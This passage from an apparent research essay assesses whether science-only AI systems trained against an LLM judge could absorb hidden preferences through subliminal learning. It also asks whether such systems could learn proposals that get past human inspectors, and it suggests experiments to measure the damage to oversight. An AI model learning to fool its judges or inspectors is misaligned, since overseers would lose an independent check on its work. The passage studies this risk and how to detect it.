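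In two of the set-ups, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the scores on which the two judges differed, and the shift disappeared. This is good evidence that the scores transmitted the hidden preference. Replacing the scores with rankings made no detectable difference in the two set-ups where they tried it, so developers can't rely on coarser scores to block the effect.

The tests most relevant to a science-only system used judges built on a different model family or on larger models, and none produced a clear shift. The judges' scores still reflected their favourite animals, but they favoured different lists, and training on those lists didn't move the model in the same direction. A physics system trained from scratch would have even less in common with a language-model judge, so it would be unlikely to pick up the judge's preferences in this way.

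That conclusion is tentative, because failing to detect an effect in models with one or two billion parameters doesn't prove that it is absent in larger ones. Kim and Choi's judges also scored each list by the probability they assigned it, while a judge of interestingness would answer a question about the content. All these experiments concern preferences or dispositions, such as a liking for cats or for rude answers. A model of humans is much more complicated, and nobody has shown that one can be transmitted this way.

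Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that a hidden preference passed most strongly through numbers, then gibberish, then medical text. If this pattern holds more widely, ordinary scientific data might transmit hidden preferences less strongly than the number lists did.

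Bengio and colleagues also suggest training narrow scientific AIs to imitate a more powerful general one. The narrow systems would keep some of its ability to generalise but know only about their own field. Subliminal learning is a bigger worry here. If a narrow system began as a copy of the general one, the two would share a base model, and removing every mention of people from the training data might not be enough to prevent subliminal learning. Starting from random weights would reduce this risk, but the system would then have to learn everything again.

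### Does the judge defeat the restriction?

The best argument that borrowing such a judge defeats the purpose of science-only training is about optimisation more than how much information the judge passes on. A judge trained on human text reacts in many ways like a person, so a system rewarded for its approval is practising on something like a human reader. The system could learn which kinds of proposal get past such a reader without representing that people exist. Some of the same tricks would probably work on human inspectors, who would then lose the independent check that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to protect. QDAIF's search exploited its judge even without training a model to win the judge's approval.

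One can also argue that the restriction should apply to everything the developers connect, because the physics system, the judge and the laboratory work as a unit that contains as rich a model of humans as any chatbot. A very capable physics system might detect that acceptance depends on something other than physics and start to study it. Defenders of science-only AI already face a version of this worry, since a powerful enough system with goals could learn about people quickly once it had a reason to.

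The best counterargument is that a judge can guide a system from outside without teaching it about people. If the system can propose only laboratory settings, it has no way to flatter or persuade the judge. The judge also chooses only which experiments to run and has no effect on their results. A proposal that fools the judge wastes laboratory time, but it doesn't make a false theory fit the measurements. Inspectors could still check independently whether the results were true, though not whether they mattered. They would also need a separate check for danger, because a dangerous experiment can be very interesting.

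The case for outside taste seems stronger for the small scorer, the readable formula and the physicists' own choices, as long as developers don't use any of them to reward the system. It also holds fairly well for a live judge used only to schedule experiments. It fails when developers train the system to win the judge's approval and also let it argue for its proposals in prose. Doing both is tempting because training on approval saves laboratory time and a written argument helps the judge understand an unusual idea. In medicine, this combination would be even harder to avoid, because a list of laboratory settings leaves out most of what patients care about.

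Developers could test how much the physics system learns about people from the judge by training two copies, one on the judge's verdicts and one on random verdicts that accept the same share of proposals. They would then give both copies the same small set of data on human choices. If the copy trained on real verdicts learned to predict those choices faster, it would probably have picked up something about people from the judge. The developers could also show human inspectors flawed proposals from both copies and count how many they approved from each. This would directly measure the damage to independent checking.
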